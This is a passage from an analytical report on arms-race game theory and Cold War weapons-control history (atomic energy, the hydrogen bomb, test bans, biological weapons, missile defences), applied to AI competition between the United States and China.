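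A government that doesn't understand the security dilemma will misread its rival's reaction. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed only at aggression, and that a country that felt threatened by it was showing a guilty conscience. Jervis traces this mistake to the belief that the other side knows one's arms are defensive, which makes any objection look like proof of hostility. He also describes the opposite mistake, made by British leaders in the 1930s, who were so conscious of how the First World War had started that they treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances.

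Officials can also miss a chance to cooperate by leaving it off their list of options. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built a railway, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It left out the case in which neither built one, which would have saved both countries the money.

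Jervis thinks the payoff that most drives the dilemma is the loss a state suffers when it restrains itself and the other side doesn't. States that can survive being cheated have time to wait, so they don't need to react to every ambiguous sign. Inspections help by giving warning. Splitting one large bargain into many small ones also helps, because each side then risks little at each step.

Technology also affects a state's best choice. If defence is easier than attack, a state can make itself much safer while making its neighbours only slightly less safe. If governments can also tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, they can arm without alarming anyone. Before 1914 most European decision-makers believed that attackers had the advantage, so they recruited allies early, armed quickly, and felt pressure to strike first once war seemed likely. These beliefs helped to bring on a war in which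 trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) presents a formal model in which an advantage for attackers can lead to better outcomes, contrary to the standard view that it always makes things worse.

Jervis also shows that making a race worse for both sides doesn't reliably produce restraint. If the worst outcome for each side is that both defect, the game becomes Chicken. In the two-state model, this happens if the first state to accelerate causes harm of 2 and the second adds 8. A state that accelerates alone then gets 4 and the one that stays behind gets −6, but if both race, each gets −8. Each state should give way if the other is certain to accelerate, so each tries to commit first and force the other to back down.

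### Relative gains

The model assumes that states care about being ahead. International relations scholars argued for years about whether they do, and why. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco defended the realist view that states must worry about who gains more because there is no world government. On this view, a state may turn down an agreement that would make it much richer if its partner would gain even more.

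*Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) discusses the formula Grieco used for this idea. If a state receives *V* and its partner receives *W*, the state's utility is *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *k* measures how sensitive the state is to the gap. This formula can supply the rivalry term, *r*, in the two-state model. Both states suffer the same harm, so a state that accelerates alone ends up ahead by *b*, and it values that gap at *k* × *b*. When *b* is 2, a *k* of 2 gives an *r* of 4, which turns the ozone-like game into a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes once *k* passes 1.5, so each state has to put more weight on the gap than on its own payoff.

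Lieshout objects that the formula permits deals that Grieco's own argument rules out. In his example, one state gains 25 units and its partner gains 60. A state that refused to let its partner gain more would reject this deal, but under the formula, with *k* at 0.7, the first state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5, so it accepts. Lieshout also criticises Grieco for ignoring what happens if there is no deal, since a state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains more.

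*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that a concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but matters much less when the underlying game was not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case, and Snidal answered with a further proof that the effect weakens as the number of states grows. Snidal had allowed that relative gains may still matter when a few states dominate, which is important for frontier AI because the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else.

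*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traces the concern for relative gains to the constraints that states face, without assuming that some states simply prefer to be ahead. The key constraint is how much states would lose by fighting. According to a summary on the student website E-IR, cooperation is unlikely when they would lose little and feasible when they would lose enough to be deterred from fighting. A neighbour's earnings from CFCs were no military threat, so *r* was close to zero for ozone.

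Powell's argument also changes what a government should study, because if *r* comes from circumstances, better defences or secure retaliatory forces could lower it without making anyone less selfish. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a political scientist, agrees with Powell but warns that repeated play does not sustain cooperation when one side can eliminate the other. Players who expect to meet again can often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because each can punish the other later, and elimination removes that later round. Anyone who believes that an AI lead would be permanent therefore cannot rely on repeated play to sustain cooperation either.

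*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a similar formula for AI. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times the rival's capability. Since safety work slows capability down, the paper concludes that states will cut safety to a bare minimum. But the formula leaves out the harm that unsafe AI would do. A state with a rivalry coefficient of zero, which cares only about its own capability, would cut safety just as far. The conclusion follows from that omission, so it can't show that rivalry would outweigh the harm.

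### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

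A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the team's "enmity" towards the others. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity works much like *r* in the two-state model.

The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

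- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*.
- It would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut makes disaster more likely by *ε*. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster, 1 − *s*, rises with enmity and the number of teams. It falls as *μ* rises, because a large *μ* means skill counts for more than corner-cutting.

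Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
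| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but they can mean less when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

In this model, the safest case is always the one where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader can be careful if it is far ahead, but has to cut its safety if the second team is close behind. This can still be safer than each team knowing only its own capability when both *μ* and enmity are low.

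Keeping everyone ignorant would be a poor basis for policy. Armstrong and colleagues themselves point out that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach an agreement. Later work also weakened the result about information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. States that learn about their rivals may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Overall, public information was less risky than private information, except in races where a small lead makes victory much more likely.

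### Leaders and laggards

Real races last for years, and states learn during them. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain knowledge of a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster that hits both states. By waiting, a state learns to get the same power more safely, but its rival may win first. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by its enmity *e*, which is always less than 1.

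In the model, a close race is not always the most dangerous. If enmity is moderate, or the state that is behind has little chance of winning, that state waits, and the danger grows as it catches up. But if the state that is behind is capable and very hostile, it will gamble on technology it doesn't yet understand, because that is its best hope of winning. The danger then falls as it catches up, since it can compete with a safer version. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, summarises the paper as showing the particular dangers of closely matched competitors, which covers only the first case.

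Safety research can also make a disaster more likely. In one example, a leader and a laggard have low enmity toward each other. If the most powerful version available to a state has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time it is deployed, both states always deploy it. Between 17% and 20% the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. Researchers who cut the risk from 21% to 16% might therefore increase the danger, because both states would then always deploy the technology. Further improvements would lower the danger again.

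Higher enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged, whereas the effect of every other factor in the model can reverse. Stafford and colleagues suggest, for example, that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to match a new American weapon, but Russia might. They advise against reading the model as a case for helping one great power catch up or pull ahead, and suggest that building trust may work better. A companion paper, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), describes another option, in which the leader shares some technical knowledge and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. This bargain can hold without outside enforcement, but when the prize for leading is large, it works only for some sizes of the gap between them.

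Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development, without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but built up a risk that could reach at most 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The experiment and a model fitted to it suggest that unsafe choices came from attitudes to risk, early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind.

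The experiment gives modest evidence about governments, which have advisers and far more at stake than its participants. The risk was also private, meaning it fell only on the participant who chose Unsafe. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of the AI race, makes the same assumption. Private risk fits a company whose faulty product would ruin only itself. Loss of control would also harm the rival, and neither the experiment nor the earlier model includes that harm.

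### What the models leave out

Most of these models simplify the race to two racers and a single prize. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If five states accelerate in the first version of the two-state model, each gets a payoff of 2 − 25 = −23, and an agreement between two of them leaves three still racing. Snidal's result partly offsets this problem, because with more rivals, each state worries less about any one of them. The single prize is also a simplification. Hatz notes that AI has uses across the whole economy, so a state could lead in some and trail in others.

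Companies, rather than states, build most frontier AI, and a company keeps its profits while the rest of the world bears nearly all of the harm. If two companies in the same country race each other, the country suffers harm from both but gains only one lead over its foreign rival. Its government might therefore gain by restraining competition at home, even if it insists on staying ahead of the rival. However, competition between the companies may have produced that lead.

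The two-state model also treats *h* as known, although experts disagree widely about it. Suppose *h* is equally likely to be 2 or 8, while *b* is 2 and *r* is 4. The average *h* is 5, so two states that know only these odds will both accelerate, and each can expect −8. If they learn the true figure before choosing, both restrain themselves when it is 8 and get 0, and both accelerate when it is 2 and get −2. Each state's expected result rises from −8 to −1. Both states therefore gain from knowing more about the technology, although knowing more about a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous. The improvement depends on both states believing the finding. If only one believes that *h* is 8, it restrains itself and the other accelerates.

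Finally, governments may disagree about what a lead is worth. Jervis describes such a dispute in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe would be almost certain if the Soviets built the bomb first. With *b* at 2 and *h* at 5, a state accelerates only if it values a lead at more than 3. If one state values it at 4 and the other at 2, the first accelerates and the second restrains itself.

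## What happened when weapons technologies posed both threats at once?

Between 1946 and 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union made several decisions about weapons that endangered everyone but also promised an advantage over the other side. Many of the officials wrote down their reasons, so it is fairly clear where each thought the threat lay. The two governments failed to agree on controls over atomic energy in 1946, and in 1950 President Truman chose to pursue the hydrogen bomb. They agreed to restrict nuclear tests in 1963 and biological weapons in 1972, though the Soviet Union secretly broke the 1972 agreement.

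### Atomic energy, 1946

In January 1946 the US State Department needed a proposal for the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. A committee led by Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, gave the work to five consultants: the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. They set out their plan that March in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which most people call *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

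Barnard and his fellow consultants began with three claims that American, British and Canadian leaders had made a few months earlier: atomic bombs were destructive on a new scale, there was no adequate defence against them, and no country could keep a monopoly. They added that the American lead could become a weakness once other countries had bombs, because the United States was reluctant to strike first. So even the only country with the bomb had something to gain from joint restriction.

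The consultants rejected a simple treaty that would have outlawed atomic bombs and sent inspectors to look for them. A reactor that supplies power also makes plutonium, which can go into a bomb, so inspectors would have had to work out what each country meant to do with its plutonium. The consultants did not believe any inspection system could do that reliably.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority should have sole charge of every activity it considered "intrinsically dangerous", from mining uranium to making plutonium. National governments and private researchers could do the rest. Nobody would then have to judge a country's intentions, because opening its own uranium mine would be a violation, a "red light" in the report's phrase, whatever the ore was for. The authority would also run reactors and do research, because an authority that only carried out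 inspections would fall behind the science and fail to recognise new dangers.

In one way this was a response to a technology threat, because the rules applied to every country alike and the report named no enemy. But the consultants feared the technology because competing states would be running it. The chapter that makes the case, "The Elimination of International Rivalry", argues that the same reactor is far less dangerous in international hands than in national ones.

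The hard part was getting from one nuclear power to none. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the plan required the United States to stop making bombs at some stage, but left the date to the American government. The United States would also disclose its secrets in stages. The committee estimated that even the first disclosures might shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by a year.

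Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not accept any agreement that eliminated American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. In the 14 June speech that launched *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the international authority but emphasized punishing violators. He insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment, and that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. He wanted punishment to be quick because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

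Baruch's proposal still covered the dangerous activities in the consultants' plan, but his main worry was that a state would cheat. The Soviet delegates could probably guess that he meant the Soviet Union.

Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. Under Baruch's proposal, the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, while under Gromyko's, the Americans would destroy the only bombs in the world without knowing what Soviet scientists were building. In the two-state model, each side was asking the other to restrain itself for a time while its rival stayed ahead. The ozone negotiators settled disputes over timing by giving some countries longer deadlines, but a longer deadline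 for the Americans in 1946 would have made the plan worse for the Soviet Union.

On 30 December the UN commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, Kihss (1946) reported that the Soviet delegate repeated his objection to losing the veto. According to a history published by OSTI, the US energy department's office for scientific information, the Soviet Union also objected because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. By early 1947 the plan had failed, and both countries continued their bomb programmes.

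Scholars have blamed the plan's design as well as the Cold War. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, list more causes, including secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. But a fairer plan might have failed too. The Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet attitude fits Nathan Sears's view that great powers put national security first. It also makes 1946 poor evidence of how a more trusting government would have responded.

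### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Some American officials wanted to respond with a crash programme to build the "super", a bomb in which an atomic explosion sets off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to go ahead.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Deuterium is cheap and designers could keep adding more, so once the bomb worked, only the difficulty of delivering it would limit its power. A bomb that an aircraft could carry might devastate hundreds of square miles. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to develop it.

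They disagreed about the terms. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the weapon, because its dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the superbomb more strongly, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to renounce it while inviting other nations to make the same pledge. The two thought the United States could probably detect a foreign test even without inspections.

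Fermi and Rabi treated the weapon as a technology threat, writing that its existence, and even the knowledge of how to build it, endangered humanity as a whole. The committee also considered the Soviet threat. The same report recommended more work on battlefield atomic weapons and an urgent study of how to make more nuclear material. Some argued that the Soviets might build a superbomb. The majority replied that an American programme would not deter them, and that the United States could respond to a Soviet superbomb with its large stock of atomic bombs. In terms of the two-state model, the majority was in effect saying that *r*, the value of being ahead, was small.

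The Atomic Energy Commission voted three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb. Its chairman, Lilienthal (1949), sent Truman both sides' views in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. Gordon Dean, in the minority, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls and build the bomb if that failed. He warned that publicly renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly".

The commission's memorandum also mentioned a different kind of threat, that perhaps ten superbombs might pollute the earth's atmosphere to a dangerous extent. If that had been right, an attacker would have poisoned its own people, and in that respect the superbomb would have resembled CFCs. About two weeks later the other dissenting commissioner, Strauss (1949), reported in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that newer studies put the number at many hundreds. He also rejected the scientists' account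 of where the threat came from. He told Truman that the danger "does not reside in its physical nature but in human behavior", and that he saw no satisfaction in the Soviet government being the only one to have the weapon.

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, made the longest case for going ahead with the superbomb. He accused the scientists of contradicting themselves by thinking the superbomb so terrible that it belonged in a class of its own, while also thinking that ordinary atomic bombs would work as well for retaliation. By his figures, it would take about 23 atomic bombs to match one superbomb that destroyed 150 square miles, and 143 to match one that destroyed 1,000 square miles.

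The scientists' position is more consistent than McMahon allowed. A weapon can be much worse for its victims without being much more useful to its owner. McMahon reported that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles, and few other Soviet cities were big enough to need a superbomb. He replied that there were other targets, such as fleets, airfields and troops in the field, and that using a few superbombs on cities would free hundreds of atomic bombs for use against the enemy's bases. An attacker might then escape with little retaliation.

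McMahon dismissed a Soviet promise without inspection as "a mere paper pledge". He thought detecting a Soviet test would come too late if the United States was far behind by then. Yet he agreed that arms races lead to war and that American cities had the most to fear from the weapon. So, as Jervis observed, the two camps differed mainly over the value of a lead. McMahon thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

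Truman sided with him on 31 January 1950. According to Coffey's *Building the hydrogen bomb*, Truman's three advisers were divided, he had made up his mind before they came to see him, and Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes. China had just become communist, and Truman had learned days earlier that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime bomb project, had spied for Moscow. Coffey thinks Truman needed to look tough. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) promised that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Joint restriction remained the official aim while both countries accelerated their weapons work.

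The United States set off its first superbomb in November 1952, with a force of 10 million tons of TNT. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that was partly fusion in August 1953, but did not test a true superbomb until November 1955. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, tried to work out what the United States would have lost by following the advisers' policy. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have carried on despite American restraint.

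| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Restraint, worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| Restraint, most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

The Soviet test of August 1953 would have alerted the Americans, who would have started a crash programme with better computers and more experimental data than they had in 1950. Without the American test of 1952, Soviet designers would not have had its evidence that a better design existed, or its fallout to study for clues. Even in the worst case, York argues, a gap of a few months would not have mattered, because turning a prototype into a large stock of weapons takes years and the United States already had plenty of atomic bombs.

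Coffey is sure that restraint would have changed nothing in the end, since the Soviets would have succeeded and the Americans would have followed. York also doubted that the superbomb could be avoided altogether, putting the chance at well below even, but he argues that the United States would have given up little by trying. York had the benefit of hindsight, whereas in January 1950 nobody knew how to build the weapon, let alone how long the Soviets would take. The Soviets had been interested since at least November 1945, when Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, sent a physicist to Copenhagen with questions for Niels Bohr, including one about a superbomb.

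The advisers were probably too hopeful that restraint would set an example. But McMahon also looks wrong about the value of a lead, since the United States had one for three years and did nothing decisive with it. He might have replied that Stalin would have been less scrupulous, and we can't tell from this history whether he would have been right.

### Nuclear tests, 1963

In March 1954, nuclear weapons first harmed people outside war on a scale that the public noticed. An American test at Bikini, in the Pacific, released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT. Radioactive fallout landed on Marshall Islanders and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

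Like CFCs, fallout from large nuclear explosions reached the stratosphere and spread around the world. It came down months or years later. One component, strontium-90, resembles calcium, so it passes from grass into milk and then into children's bones and teeth. Researchers in St Louis found about 50 times as much strontium-90 in the baby teeth of children born in 1963 as in those of children born in 1950. A country's tests also hurt its own people most directly. The US National Cancer Institute later estimated that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests would cause tens of thousands of thyroid cancers among Americans, though with a very wide margin of error.

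The three nuclear powers of the time stopped all testing in late 1958, without a treaty, but in July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to resume. *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, a history by the American Institute of Physics, describes how the weapons designer Andrei Sakharov objected that new tests would yield little technically and would damage international security. According to von Hippel (2017), Khrushchev answered that the tests would show the Americans that the Soviet Union could not be intimidated. That autumn Soviet scientists exploded a 50-megaton bomb, still the largest ever. In 1962 there were 178 nuclear tests worldwide, more than in any other year.

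The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 sobered both sides, but they still could not agree to ban every test. Scientists abroad could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. Khrushchev would accept no more than three. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which avoided this problem. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows underground tests if the debris stays inside the testing country's borders. The treaty provides for no inspectors, because each side could already detect the banned tests from outside.

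Afterwards the two main rivals tested more than before, but underground. The counts below come from the usual published totals, and "atmospheric" includes the few underwater and space tests.

| | Atmospheric, to the end of 1963 | Underground, to the end of 1963 | Atmospheric, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |

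Each country carried out about two-thirds of its tests after the ban, but fallout still fell sharply. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked at about 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, roughly a twentieth of the dose from natural sources, and has since dropped to about 0.005. Tests had also nearly doubled the radioactive carbon in the northern hemisphere's air, which has since fallen as plants and oceans absorbed it. The treaty explains only part of the decline, because 1961 and 1962 were years of exceptionally heavy testing and some slowdown was probably coming anyway. France and China, which were behind in the arms race and still had basic weapons to prove, refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

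President Kennedy gave Americans four reasons for the treaty: lower tension, less fallout, fewer new nuclear powers and a slower arms race. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had doubts about slowing the arms race, and supported the treaty on condition that the United States conduct a vigorous programme of underground tests and be ready to resume testing in the atmosphere if the Soviets cheated. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

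This is about as close to a natural experiment as the subject offers. The same two governments, with the same weapons and the same rivalry, gave up the tests that poisoned their own citizens but continued the underground tests that helped them compete. We would expect this if policy depended on the source of the threat, but other explanations also fit. The tests that spread fallout were also the ones that foreigners could detect, and underground testing was a ready substitute, as the newer gases were for CFCs. The failed talks on a complete ban suggest that detection mattered a good deal. But better detection alone did not end underground testing, which both countries gave up only in the early 1990s, when their rivalry was fading.

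### Biological weapons, 1969–1992

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War when President Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969. He ordered the stocks destroyed and limited research to defence. In public he described a threat from the technology, saying that the weapons could have uncontrollable consequences and might cause epidemics across the world.

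His advisers had more strategic reasons. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads hardly needed them. But if the United States showed that they worked, poorer states might copy it and acquire a cheap way to kill large numbers of Americans. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells emphasise this side of the decision. Fear of the technology and fear of rivals were both reasons to give the weapons up, and Nixon did so without waiting for Moscow. In the two-state model, *r* was so low that restraint was the better choice whatever the other side did.

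The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members may not develop, make or stockpile biological agents except in types and quantities that they can justify for peaceful purposes. The convention has no inspectors, but a government that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch had rejected this arrangement for atomic bombs, but American officials were willing to accept it for weapons they had already given up.

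The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people to work on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and American officials suspected otherwise but could not prove it for years. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

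Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and had assumed that the Americans were hiding their programme. If Soviet leaders thought so too, the absence of inspections not only let the Soviet Union cheat but also left it no way to find out that the Americans weren't cheating. Alibek had an obvious motive to present the Soviet programme as defensive, though, and his leaders may simply have wanted the weapons.

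The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak is hard to reconcile with the theory that states restrain technologies that harm them at home. The victims were Soviet citizens, yet the weapons programme continued. Secrecy helped it continue, because people who blamed contaminated meat had no reason to campaign against the anthrax plant.

The United States did not restart its own offensive programme when the truth came out. It would have gained little by doing so, for the same reasons that had persuaded Nixon to end it. Attempts to add inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001, when the American government rejected a draft, arguing that inspectors would probably miss cheating and might expose companies' secrets. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so a factory visit may not show which purpose it serves. The State Department has continued to accuse Russia of keeping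 an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### When rivals agreed to hold back

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, also from 1972, shows that rivals can restrict a technology that does no shared physical harm. Although interceptors that shoot down missiles sound purely defensive, a side that could block the other's retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and the other side would build more missiles to get through. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore limited themselves to two sites each, later one, with no more than 100 interceptors at a site. Each could check the other's compliance by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites. In 1983 the Americans spotted a large Soviet radar in a forbidden location, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and took the radar down. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew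 because it wanted defences against other countries, such as North Korea.

| | Harm apart from the contest | Military value of what states would give up | Could rivals check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | None short of war | Very high | Only with international ownership | No agreement |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Feared, then discounted | Disputed | Tests, probably | Acceleration |
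| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Fallout | Limited, since underground tests continued | Yes | Both kept to it |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Possible epidemics | Low for nuclear powers | No | Soviet violation |
| Missile defences, 1972 | None | Doubtful | Yes | Lasted until 2002 |

The rivals agreed to limit missile defences without a separate shared harm, and the presence of one did not stop the Soviet Union from violating the agreement on biological weapons. All three agreements covered things that the rivals thought they could do without. When they could also check on each other, the agreement held or they caught the violation. They could not do so for biological weapons, and the Soviet Union cheated for about twenty years.

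This argument would be circular if the only evidence that states placed little value on a weapon were that they gave it up, but two of the cases have separate evidence. Nixon gave up biological weapons before there was any treaty, and the United States shut its one permitted missile defence site in 1976, within months of completing it. A weapon's value is also partly a matter of opinion. If Truman had accepted his scientific advisers' estimate of the superbomb, he would have seen about as little value in it as Nixon saw in biological weapons.

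The timing suggests another explanation, that agreement may have become easier once each side was vulnerable to the other. In 1946 only one side had the bomb, and in 1950 the other had only just tested one. By 1963 each could do terrible damage to the other, and by 1972 neither could hope to survive a full attack. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues make a similar argument about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Powell's argument implies that secure retaliation would lower *r*. Five decisions, mostly by the same two governments, are too few to separate the effect of vulnerability from the other causes, especially as the negotiators of 1972 had learned from 1963.

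### Are weapons a fair comparison for AI?

Critics of the comparison point out that a bomb is a single kind of weapon, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. According to Hatz, they also note that companies do much of the work on AI, software is hard to detect, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology is changing fast.

There is a serious economic difference between the hydrogen bomb and AI. The Atomic Energy Commission could see no peacetime use for the bomb, so a country that renounced it lost only military power. In the two-state model, with *r* at 4, a state will hold back alone from a technology with no civilian benefit only if the harm exceeds 4. If the benefit is 20, the harm has to exceed 24. Governments would therefore need to fear AI far more than a weapon to hold back from it to the same degree.

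Another difference favours restraint on AI. Apart from accidents and tests, a hydrogen bomb harms people only when a government uses it, so Strauss had a point when he located the danger in human behaviour. Loss of control over an AI system could hurt the country that built it without anyone there intending it. That gives its government a selfish reason for caution, which Truman did not have once his advisers had discounted the risk of polluting the atmosphere.

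Nuclear technology also looked broader in 1946 than the objection suggests. Many people expected reactors to power whole economies, and the consultants were trying to separate a few dangerous steps from many useful ones. Baruch conceded that the dividing line was "not hard and fast" and would need constant revision. Biology is even closer to AI, since the same skills and equipment are used for medicine and war. The 1972 convention had to ban a purpose because banning the techniques would have shut down the drug industry, and it was the agreement that the Soviet Union broke in secret.

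The two cases most like AI are the plan that failed and the treaty that one side violated. The agreements that worked dealt with narrow, visible things, such as an explosion in the air or a field of interceptors. Hatz defends the nuclear comparison partly because people can learn from it what won't work for AI. Some scholars in her review look for a physical bottleneck that governments could monitor, and suggest that advanced chips could be controlled as uranium and plutonium are. Others look at cooperation on safety. Ding studied American attempts to share nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that the more complex methods needed a great deal of trust, because explaining them could reveal secrets about the weapons.

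An agreement to restrict all AI development would face the same problems as the 1946 talks on atomic weapons, including who would stop first. A ban on one dangerous practice would have a better chance if rivals could detect violations from outside and could get most of the practice's benefits another way, as the nuclear powers did when they moved their tests underground.

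## Where have the United States and China said the AI threat lies, and what did they do?

Since 2023 the American and Chinese governments have both described AI as dangerous in itself and as dangerous in the other's hands. They publicly agree that people must keep control of it, but they have acted mostly out of fear of each other. They did not agree to warn each other about serious accidents until autumn 2026.

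### Bletchley and the chip controls

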